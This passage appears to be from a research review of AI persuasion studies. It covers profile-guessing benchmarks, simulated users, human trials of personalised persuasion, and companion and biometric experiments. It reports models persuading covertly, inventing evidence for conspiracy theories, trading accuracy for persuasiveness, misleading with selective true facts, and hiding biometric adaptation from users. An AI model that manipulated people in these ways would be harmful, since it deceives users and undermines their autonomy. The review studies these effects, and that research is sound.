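The analyser's guesses worked better than their accuracy would suggest. In DeepSeek-v3.2's debates, replacing a wrong profile with a guess raised similarity to the true profile from 47% to 52% and increased the effect by 0.53 points. Replacing the guess with the true profile raised similarity to 100% but added only 0.17 points. In consultations, the guess did slightly better than the true profile. Han and colleagues suggest that the analyser picks out the details that matter to the conversation, and that the rest of the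 profile isn't needed. Another possibility is that any careful rereading of the conversation helps. An experimenter could test this by giving the persuader an equally careful analysis of the user's arguments, with no information about the user's character.

Wrong profiles also raised the personalisation scores in debates and consultations, though they lowered them in requests. In DeepSeek-v3.2's consultations, this score was 6.80 with no profile, 7.12 with the trained analyser's guess and 7.22 with a wrong profile. The judge was given the true profile, yet in debates and consultations it scored messages tailored to someone else higher than messages written without a profile. It may be rewarding messages for looking personal. These scores don't show whether human readers would make the same mistake.

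Some of these differences may be due to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error to check them against. If the scores of individual conversations had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.25 points in debates and nearly 0.6 in the scenarios with fewer conversations. Then the gain from a wrong profile in debates is probably real for DeepSeek-v3.2 but not for Qwen3-8B, and none of the differences between profiles in consultations is reliable.

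### Whether the simulated users react like people

DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote the profiles, played the users and judged the conversations. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own arguments, since it ranked eighth of the ten persuaders. The larger risk is that the users it plays reveal their traits in ways that language models find easy to recognise. The trained analyser learned from users played by DeepSeek and was then tested on users played by DeepSeek, much as UDP learned to recognise the same 16 personas that generated its test users.

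Han and colleagues checked the simulated users against real debates from the forum. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. The judge's effect scores had an AUC of 96.0 on complete human debates. When the researchers replaced the poster's last reply with one written by the simulated user, the AUC fell to 66.9 with a persona and 60.5 without one.

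The judge is therefore good at recognising whether a real person has changed their mind, which is often plain from their last reply. The simulated user is much worse at changing its mind when the real person did. Ranking a successful debate and a failed one by its replies would give the wrong order a third of the time. Adding the persona recovers only 6.4 of the 35.5 points lost without one.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied the same forum in more detail. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models played the poster, without a profile, and decided whether each reply had changed their view. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 did best.

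GLM-4.7 was too resistant. In 31% of its decisions, it rejected a reply that had persuaded the real poster. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was too receptive, and in 38% of its decisions it accepted a reply that had failed to persuade the poster. The same persuader would probably look far more effective against Gemini than against GLM.

People and models also responded to different features of a reply. Material that went beyond the original post made a reply more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Planners trained on simulated users, such as TRIP and UDP, could therefore learn to cite a charity's ratings when a story would be more persuasive to a real donor. Simulating users with several models might not solve the problem, because Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with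 one another considerably more than with people.

Adding stubbornness to the profile can make a simulated user object more often, but not necessarily when a real user would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations.

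The simulator's objections depended more than real users' did on whether the chatbot was right. After a challenge, the simulator pushed back 21% of the time when another model judged the chatbot's position correct and 49% when it judged it incorrect. For real users, the figures were 19% and 24%. In one case, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the reasoning. The real user repeated the claim, while the simulator corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Simulated users like this one would reward a persuader for being right far more than real people would.

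Showing the simulator examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still didn't object more after a challenge than after an endorsement. Simulators based on two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did object more after a challenge, but they pushed back at least twice as often as people after both. Huang therefore recommends testing each simulator separately. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that more capable models were not necessarily more faithful simulators. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than the people did.

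Han and colleagues made one direct comparison between simulated users and people. Five participants described themselves and then debated with a fixed persuader in 50 conversations. Simulated users with the same profiles debated the same topics with the same persuader. The judge gave similar average effect scores, 4.94 for people and 4.77 for their simulated versions. Scores for the paired conversations had correlations of 0.50 for quality, 0.48 for personalisation and 0.45 for effect.

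With 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65, and five people can't represent the public. The topic alone could also produce a correlation, since some opinions are harder to defend no matter who holds them. Pairing each person with a simulated version of somebody else would show whether the profile mattered. The study's web page also showed participants a ready-written opinion as their own post, so they may have been defending views they didn't hold. The effect scores are based on the judge's reading of their replies, not on participants' own reports afterwards of whether they had changed their minds.

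### Guessing about real people

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) argues that tests with simulated users can detect persuasive arguments but can't measure their effect, which depends on who the user is and what they already think. Gausen works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that prefers randomised trials with people. In one set of experiments, 16,000 people played games in which they had an incentive to withhold information from their partner if that partner was an AI. The AI systems were still better than humans at extracting the secrets.

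A later guessing game measures more directly how well models can infer hidden information. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the game covered 5,060 conversations with real people. Human guessers were right 53% of the time and the best general-purpose model about 57%. Open models with additional training reached up to 74%.

These figures are easier to interpret than similarity to a partly invented profile, because each guess about a real person was either right or wrong. They also suggest that ordinary models are little better than people at this task and that training makes a large difference. The trained analyser in Ψ-Bench also improved on its starting model, but it only had to recognise characters played by another model.

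In the hospital example, tailoring helps only if the agent's guesses are right more than two thirds of the time. An agent that always acted on its guesses and was right 57% of the time would average 5.43 points, less than the 5.5 it would get by citing the accounts to everyone. At 74% it would average 5.56. Even the best guesser would therefore gain very little, and only if it guessed traits that affect persuasion as accurately as it guessed in the game.

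The Ψ-Bench analyser's instructions require it to fill in every entry and forbid words such as "possibly", which makes it hard for the persuader to tell good guesses from bad ones. The persuader sees "accountant" stated just as confidently whether the user mentioned an office full of ledgers or the analyser picked a likely job. If the analyser left entries blank, or gave each one a probability that matched how often such guesses proved right, the persuader could use a generic argument when it knew too little.

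Asking the user is often more reliable than guessing, as it was for the hospital's agent with Ruth. But Ψ-Bench gives the persuader little reason to ask, because a message that only asks questions uses a third of the conversation.

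## Two human trials of supplied profiles: the GPT-4 debates and the UK political study

Tests with simulated users can't show how real people respond to an agent that already knows something about them. Two research teams have run trials with human participants and supplied profiles. One found that GPT-4 was considerably more persuasive than a human opponent when it had six personal details about the participant. The other, with more than 80 times as many participants, found that personal data increased persuasion by less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of the difference in results is explained by the different comparisons the teams made.

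### The GPT-4 debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), matched 900 Americans with an opponent for a timed online debate. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate was about one of 30 propositions on American society, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers sorted these propositions into three groups by how strongly people felt about them. Combining opponent type, access to personal information and topic group gave 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

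The software assigned each participant to argue for or against the proposition, whatever their own view. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Before and after the debate, they rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the scale where necessary, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. They compared the odds of a higher final rating in each condition with the odds in debates between two people who had no data about each other.

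| Opponent | Personal data | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Baseline | |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data differed significantly from the human baseline. Without the data, its lead over human opponents could easily have been chance (p = 0.30).

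Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This percentage is the main result converted from odds 1.812 times as high, using 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. Converting the interval in the same way gives a range from 56% to 72%. The percentage leaves out ties, which are likely to be common on a five-point scale, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 won 64.4% of its debates or changed the minds of 64.4% of its opponents.

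Both figures combine the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data, with 150 people in each group, isolates the second effect. The odds were about 1.49 times as high with the data (1.812 / 1.219), a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 117% for the increase in odds, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large.

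The trial also had no group that skipped the debate, so it measures GPT-4's advantage over other opponents, not its effect compared with no conversation. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move further towards the side they had argued for. Arguing for a position can strengthen a person's belief in it, so GPT-4's advantage may come partly from counteracting that tendency. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues estimated GPT-4's advantage over human opponents at 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

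How GPT-4 used the data is unclear. The researchers measured features such as emotional tone, analytical language and ease of reading, and found almost no difference between its arguments with and without personal data. They suggest that it chose different issues to raise, but do not draw a firm conclusion. An experimenter could test whether accurate data mattered by giving GPT-4 another participant's details, as Han and colleagues did in Ψ-Bench.

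Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI in about three quarters of its debates. Those who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position, which fits Tomaino's finding that people argue back less against an AI. Another possible explanation is that well-made arguments led people to suspect an AI. After adjusting for this belief, GPT-4 with personal data still had an advantage of 70.2%, down from 81.2%.

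### Three ways of personalising in the UK political study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared personalised agents with otherwise similar agents that had no personal data. This is the British research that Simon describes, although the full sample of 76,977 adults across three experiments was larger than Simon's figure. Participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Each person rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100, explained their opinion in writing and then chatted with a model that argued for a particular position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

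The researchers supplied personal data in three ways:

1. **Prompt:** The software added the participant's opening rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
2. **Fine-tuning:** The researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. About half of these training examples included the rating, the explanation and nine further details, such as age, party, political knowledge, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to the person.
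3. **Reward model:** They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked the one with the best prediction. In about half the conversations, it could use the same personal data as in fine-tuning.

To combine the results, the researchers gave more weight to precise estimates. If Δᵢ is the gain in one comparison and seᵢ is its standard error, the pooled gain is

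Δ = Σ(Δᵢ / seᵢ²) / Σ(1 / seᵢ²)

Using personal data moved opinions by a further 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. No method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so the personal data added only about a twentieth to the effect.

The agent without personal data could still respond to what the user typed. If a user mentioned opposing a tax because they ran a small shop, a profile with the same fact would add nothing. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of giving extra data to an agent that can already adapt to the user's messages, not the effect of that adaptation itself.

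The study's comparison with static messages doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation either, because a conversation can also include more arguments and hold people's attention longer. A better control would be an agent that sends an equally long series of messages whose content doesn't depend on the replies.

The personalised reward model also controlled less of the conversation than a strategy planner does. The researchers assigned each conversation an overall strategy at random, and the reward model could only select among replies written under that strategy. It could select the fact most relevant to a shopkeeper, but it couldn't switch to a story if the shopkeeper would respond better to one. Planners such as TRIP aim to choose the strategy that suits each person.

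### Larger gains from training and information

Several other changes increased persuasion by more than personal data did.

| Change to the agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
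| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Replacing GPT-4o from August 2024 with the version from March 2025 | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training and prompting matter more than personalisation. But for the leading commercial models, the reward model added only slightly more than personal data did. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

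The reward model is the closest this study came to planning. It scored only the next reply, but the score took account of the conversation so far, so some of its 2.32-point gain could come from adapting to the user. It also gave higher scores to replies with more facts, which raised the number of checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation. Across the study's prompts, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so the added claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest might come from better arguments, better wording or adaptation, which the experiments don't separate.

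The strategies that depended most on the listener did poorly. Each model received one of eight prompts, and the basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing, which connects an argument to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic prompt. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Deep canvassing works well in some face-to-face campaigns, but in a nine-minute chat the questions leave the agent less time to argue.

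Another prompt described all these strategies and let the model decide which to use as the conversation went on. It was less persuasive than giving everyone facts and evidence. This result counts against adaptive planning, but not conclusively, because nobody had trained the models to choose strategies well, and an average over all participants could hide a minority who would have responded better to a story.

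### Why the results differ

| | GPT-4 debates | UK political study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 Americans | 76,977 British adults |
| Task | Argue an assigned side against the clock | Discuss one's own opinion freely |
| Personal data | Six demographic details | Opinion and reasons, often with demographic and political details |
| Comparison for the main result | A human without data | A similar agent without data |
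| Outcome | Odds of a higher rating from 1 to 5 | Average shift on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Main result | 81.2% higher odds | 0.43 points |

The choice of comparison group makes the largest difference. The 81.2% figure includes the advantage GPT-4 has over human opponents without using personal data. Both groups behind the 0.43-point figure talked to an AI, so that figure leaves out the effect of talking to one.

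The studies' different outcome measures also make the gap look wider. A large change in odds can correspond to a modest change in the share of people affected. If 20% of people reached a certain rating after debating a human, raising the odds by 81.2% would increase the share to 31%. If only 5% did so, the share would rise to less than 9%. Converting either percentage into points on the British scale would require knowing how far each person moved.

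Personal data may be more useful when the agent can't learn much from the conversation. In the UK study, the profile consisted largely of opinions and reasons that people would probably mention anyway. In the debates, participants argued for an assigned position, so their messages revealed little about their own views. GPT-4 also had only three turns and wrote one or two sentences in each. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the same profile to agents in short and long chats.

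Finally, the key comparison, GPT-4 with and without personal data, included only 300 people, and small-sample estimates that barely reach significance tend to be too high. The UK study is therefore the better guide to what a supplied profile adds to an ordinary political conversation.

### Tailored messages without a conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), reached a conclusion similar to the UK study's. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on political topics in schools. Participants received one of four treatments or a control in which the subject was board games:

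- a generic message
- a message tailored to details such as religion, income, occupation, home city and party
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

The treatments generally moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the direct conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or larger, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43. Their results are evidence against a large benefit from tailoring, but are compatible with the small one in the UK study.

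GPT-4 also received the profile in both types of conversation, so the experiments don't show what a profile adds to a conversation. The finding that conversation was no better than a single message contradicts the UK study, which had far more participants and found a clear advantage for conversation.

The motivational interview was usually the least effective treatment, and it had no clear effect on immigration. In this treatment, GPT-4 paid the most attention to what the participant said but was not allowed to introduce new arguments. Like the result for deep canvassing, this suggests that listening doesn't make up for a lack of information. Argyle and colleagues also grouped participants by their original opinion. Some groups were easier to persuade, but the four treatments generally had similar effects within each group, so there was no sign of the crossover that makes tailoring worthwhile.

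Other researchers have found significant benefits from tailoring with language models. In a 2024 series of experiments, ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits or values. Extroverts, for example, tended to prefer an iPhone advertisement written for extroverts. Tailoring worked less well for some other traits and had no reliable effect for agreeableness.

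Most of these experiments compared messages aimed at different kinds of people, so part of the apparent benefit may have come from mismatched messages persuading less than generic ones would have. The last experiment did include generic advertisements. Its 297 participants had completed a personality questionnaire months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote for each person's most distinctive trait. Participants said how much they would spend but did not have to buy anything. Those who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more than those who first saw a generic one. For a pair of trainers, the difference was not significant.

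Holidays may leave more room for tailoring than politics. An advertisement can promise one reader quiet museums and another a lively evening out, and both may be right to want the trip. Someone who opposes a policy usually has an objection, and answering it may require evidence more than a suitable tone.

### Expert persuaders against a generic AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that an AI following the same strategy with everyone was more persuasive than skilled people. This suggests that personal attention isn't essential to persuasion. They published their results in June 2026 and revised them in November. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included world-championship debaters and professional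 canvassers.

In the first three experiments, the AI systems always used the information strategy from the earlier UK study to try to change opinions about British policies. They were 6.0 points more persuasive than the debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000. The gap fell to 4.1 points after coaching, in which the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at important moments. The AI systems were 5.9 points more persuasive than the canvassers.

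The human persuaders could adapt to each person, and many tried. In 71% of the human conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to stories with people who were hard to convince. Even so, the result does not suggest a large advantage from human adaptation.

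Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it provided. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in its conversations from about 37 to 12.

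Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for claims, the difference between humans and AI was less than a point and no longer significant. This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage came from its output, but weaker evidence that it came from the claims themselves, because the limits changed length, speed and content at once. People also felt less understood by the limited AI and enjoyed its conversations less, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further.

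In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed Claude to give everyone concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

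Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 pence per person, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but the charity received less than three times as much money from Claude's group as from the canvassers' group, because some people would have donated anyway.

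These effects were mostly short-lived. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectable. When the researchers offered the donation group another £1 after about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave. In the earlier UK study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

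### Changing opinions and prompting action

The best strategy for changing someone's opinion may not be the best for getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

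The researchers compared eight strategies in that experiment. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective way to get signatures, increasing them by 16.2 points. The most effective way to get signatures was a combined strategy that let the model choose among all the others during the conversation, which increased them by 23.7 points. In the UK study of opinions, a similar combined prompt had been less effective than facts.

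This is the most encouraging result in these experiments for an agent that chooses its strategy during a conversation. But the combined strategy's advantage was modest, since the best single strategy, which helped people make concrete plans to act, raised signing by 21.2 points. The combined strategy may also have worked because the model could use several techniques with everyone. An experimenter could test whether it adapted usefully to individuals by comparing it with an agent that used the same mixture of techniques in a fixed order.

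A condition's effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing in either experiment. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Still, the 0.43-point gain from personal data was a change in opinions, and it may be a poor guide to how much the same data would increase donations.

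Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. If the same applied to the hospital's appeal, it would help the agent to know whether Ruth needed convincing or only needed a convenient way to give. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers don't report that different strategies worked best for the two groups.

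### Persuasion and accuracy

In the UK political study, the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. This version was more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the open models, choosing replies with a reward model reduced accuracy by 2.2 points.

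The researchers also examined the combinations of model, prompt and training that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive. These combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points. The conversations they produced contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Conversations in the average condition contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This was a mild test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims didn't predict greater persuasion in the rest of the data either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that produces many facts quickly may just make more mistakes.

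Listeners can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In the trials with expert persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive.

Telling an agent to use only accurate arguments reduces its persuasiveness more when it is arguing for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. With its normal safeguards, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.55 points and lowered it by 11.0.

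The instruction reduced the average rise in belief in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. The overall average was a rise of 4.55 points, so belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest, well below the original 11.9. By this calculation, weaker arguments contributed slightly more to the smaller effect than noncompliance did, although Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to noncompliance.

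GPT-4o could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and omitting context. The hospital's agent could do the same to Ruth by quoting correct figures for patient care and leaving out a large increase in administrative costs. Checking each claim separately would not reveal the omission.

Safeguards varied widely among newer models. Costello and colleagues gave four of them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories instead and lowered belief by 14 points.

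Participants also differed in how much an AI could change their beliefs. The estimated gap in belief between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Like the traits that predicted donations in Persuasion for Good, these differences help in deciding whom to approach, but not in deciding how to approach them.

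## Rapport and engagement: a four-week companion trial and a body-signal experiment

Most participants in the political trials talked to an agent once, for about ten minutes. An agent that people use every day has time to become familiar, which might make them easier to persuade or might only bring them back for more conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how friendly a model was and followed its users for a month. Wei and colleagues studied an agent that adjusted to people's heart rate and pupil size from one reply to the next.

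### Setting a model's friendliness

Kirk's team, from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the model behaved like a friend, joking, expressing emotions, claiming experiences that software can't have and disclosing more about themselves over time. Others were formal and impersonal, like a tool.

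The researchers controlled this inside the model instead of describing it in the instructions. Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one friend-like and one tool-like version, the team found a list of numbers v, called a steering vector, that pushes the model from one style towards the other. During conversations, the software changed the numbers h at one layer to

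h + λv

The settings ran from λ = −1, the most tool-like, to λ = 1, the friendliest, in steps of 0.5. Steering made the level of friendliness hard for participants to change. In simulated tests, asking a steered model to act more like a tool or a close friend changed its style by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The same requests changed the style of models given only written instructions by about four points.

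The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave half of them a model with summaries of their earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation.

Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. On the last day, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took longer, but participants received the same pay either way.

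### Falling appeal and growing attachment

The table compares the two friend-like settings with the two tool-like ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Average lead of friend-like models | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | Little change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 | Fell with all models, faster with friend-like ones |
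| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose with all models, faster with friend-like ones |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 | Little change |

People found the friend-like models more engaging than the tool-like ones at first, but this lead shrank by 62%. Slightly more than half of the change came from the tool-like models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation while the friend-like models' ratings fell by 0.17. Appeal and attachment both peaked at the moderate friendliness setting of 0.5 and were lower for the friendliest model.

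End-of-week sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on. They became more reluctant to lose the AI, but they didn't feel closer to it.

At the end, 44% of the daily users chose to say goodbye. Their odds of doing so were 2.02 times those of people who had a single conversation, which implies a rate of about 28% in the single-conversation trial. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the difference may not be due to the extra conversations. People can also say goodbye for reasons other than affection. Many said goodbye to the most tool-like model, and 15.8% of those who did felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other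 settings.

Liking for the AI and sadness at parting from it both increased in 45.2% of participants, while another 23.0% liked the AI less but became sadder to lose it. The researchers call this second pattern a signal of dependency, although their main classification counts even a tiny change in either direction. Friend-like models made the pattern more common, with about one extra case for every 23 people, and did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

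The model's memory is the part of the trial closest to personal planning, because the summaries gave it a user model built from earlier conversations. Participants noticed the memory, rating it 83.6 out of 100 compared with 33.0 for models without one, but it had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI. Friendliness also created an illusion of personalisation, as participants whose model had no memory rated it 13.2 points more personalised if it was friend-like. The model judge in Ψ-Bench sometimes made a similar mistake, giving high personalisation scores to messages written for someone else.

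### The missing link to persuasion

Gausen points out that an AI system could use rapport, or what it has learned through a relationship, to persuade someone more effectively. In the trial, people felt slightly more comfortable (by 2.5 points) sharing personal thoughts with friend-like models, which offers some support for the idea that rapport helps a system learn about people. But Kirk and colleagues don't report whether those models were more persuasive.

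The researchers collected data on influence but reserved their analysis for a separate paper. In the policy conversations, the model argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. Each week, participants also discussed whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, whether to stay in the study, and a moral dilemma. Because the researchers assigned friendliness at random, comparing donations across friendliness levels would test whether friendliness makes people give more. That would be stronger evidence than the correlation between closeness and donations that Genç and colleagues found.

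A later experiment with a different assistant suggests that regular use and growing trust don't produce much persuasion by themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had American voters use a general-purpose assistant for four weeks. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the assistant covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

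The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot embedded in the final survey moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to discuss basic income. The covert group had 92,308 conversations with the assistant, but 40% of its members never had one that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the assistant influenced only the other 60%, its effect on them was still just 0.057 standard deviations, but they had usually seen only a few brief mentions rather than a sustained argument.

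The assistant was more persuasive when people had a reason to discuss the subject. During the first month, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to it about social media. People whose assistant presented a positive view moved 0.168 standard deviations toward that view compared with people whose assistant presented a balanced one. The experiment does not rule out that trust helps persuasion, because everyone had the same period to build it. Testing this would require giving some people an unfamiliar assistant that makes the same case as the familiar one.

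### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Wei and colleagues tested a way of adapting to people during a conversation that doesn't depend on what they say. They recruited 24 people through a university, and each held four spoken conversations in a virtual reality headset. GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions the participants had chosen from a list, in replies of at most two sentences.

Sensors in the headset recorded heart rate and the diameter of each pupil. For each turn, the software calculated how much these varied between the appearance of the chatbot's message and the participant's reply. With sensing on, it sent the results to the model along with the person's resting averages. The model also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. No fixed rule linked a particular reading to a particular response. With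 sensing off, the model received neither the signals nor the instructions.

Each participant had one conversation with sensing on and one with it off, in varying order, before learning about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their signals, and they had another conversation of each kind. The sensors were built into the headset, so nothing visible changed between conditions.

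| | Sensing off | Sensing on |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness before disclosure, from 1 to 7 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Perceived persuasiveness advantage after disclosure | | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Conversations that moved opinions towards the chatbot | 12 of 46 | 25 of 47 |
| Share of chatbot replies containing a question mark | 91.9% | 67.9% |

Before disclosure, sensing raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 1.42 points (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). The researchers also measured attitude change by comparing participants' agreement with each statement before and after the conversation. Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

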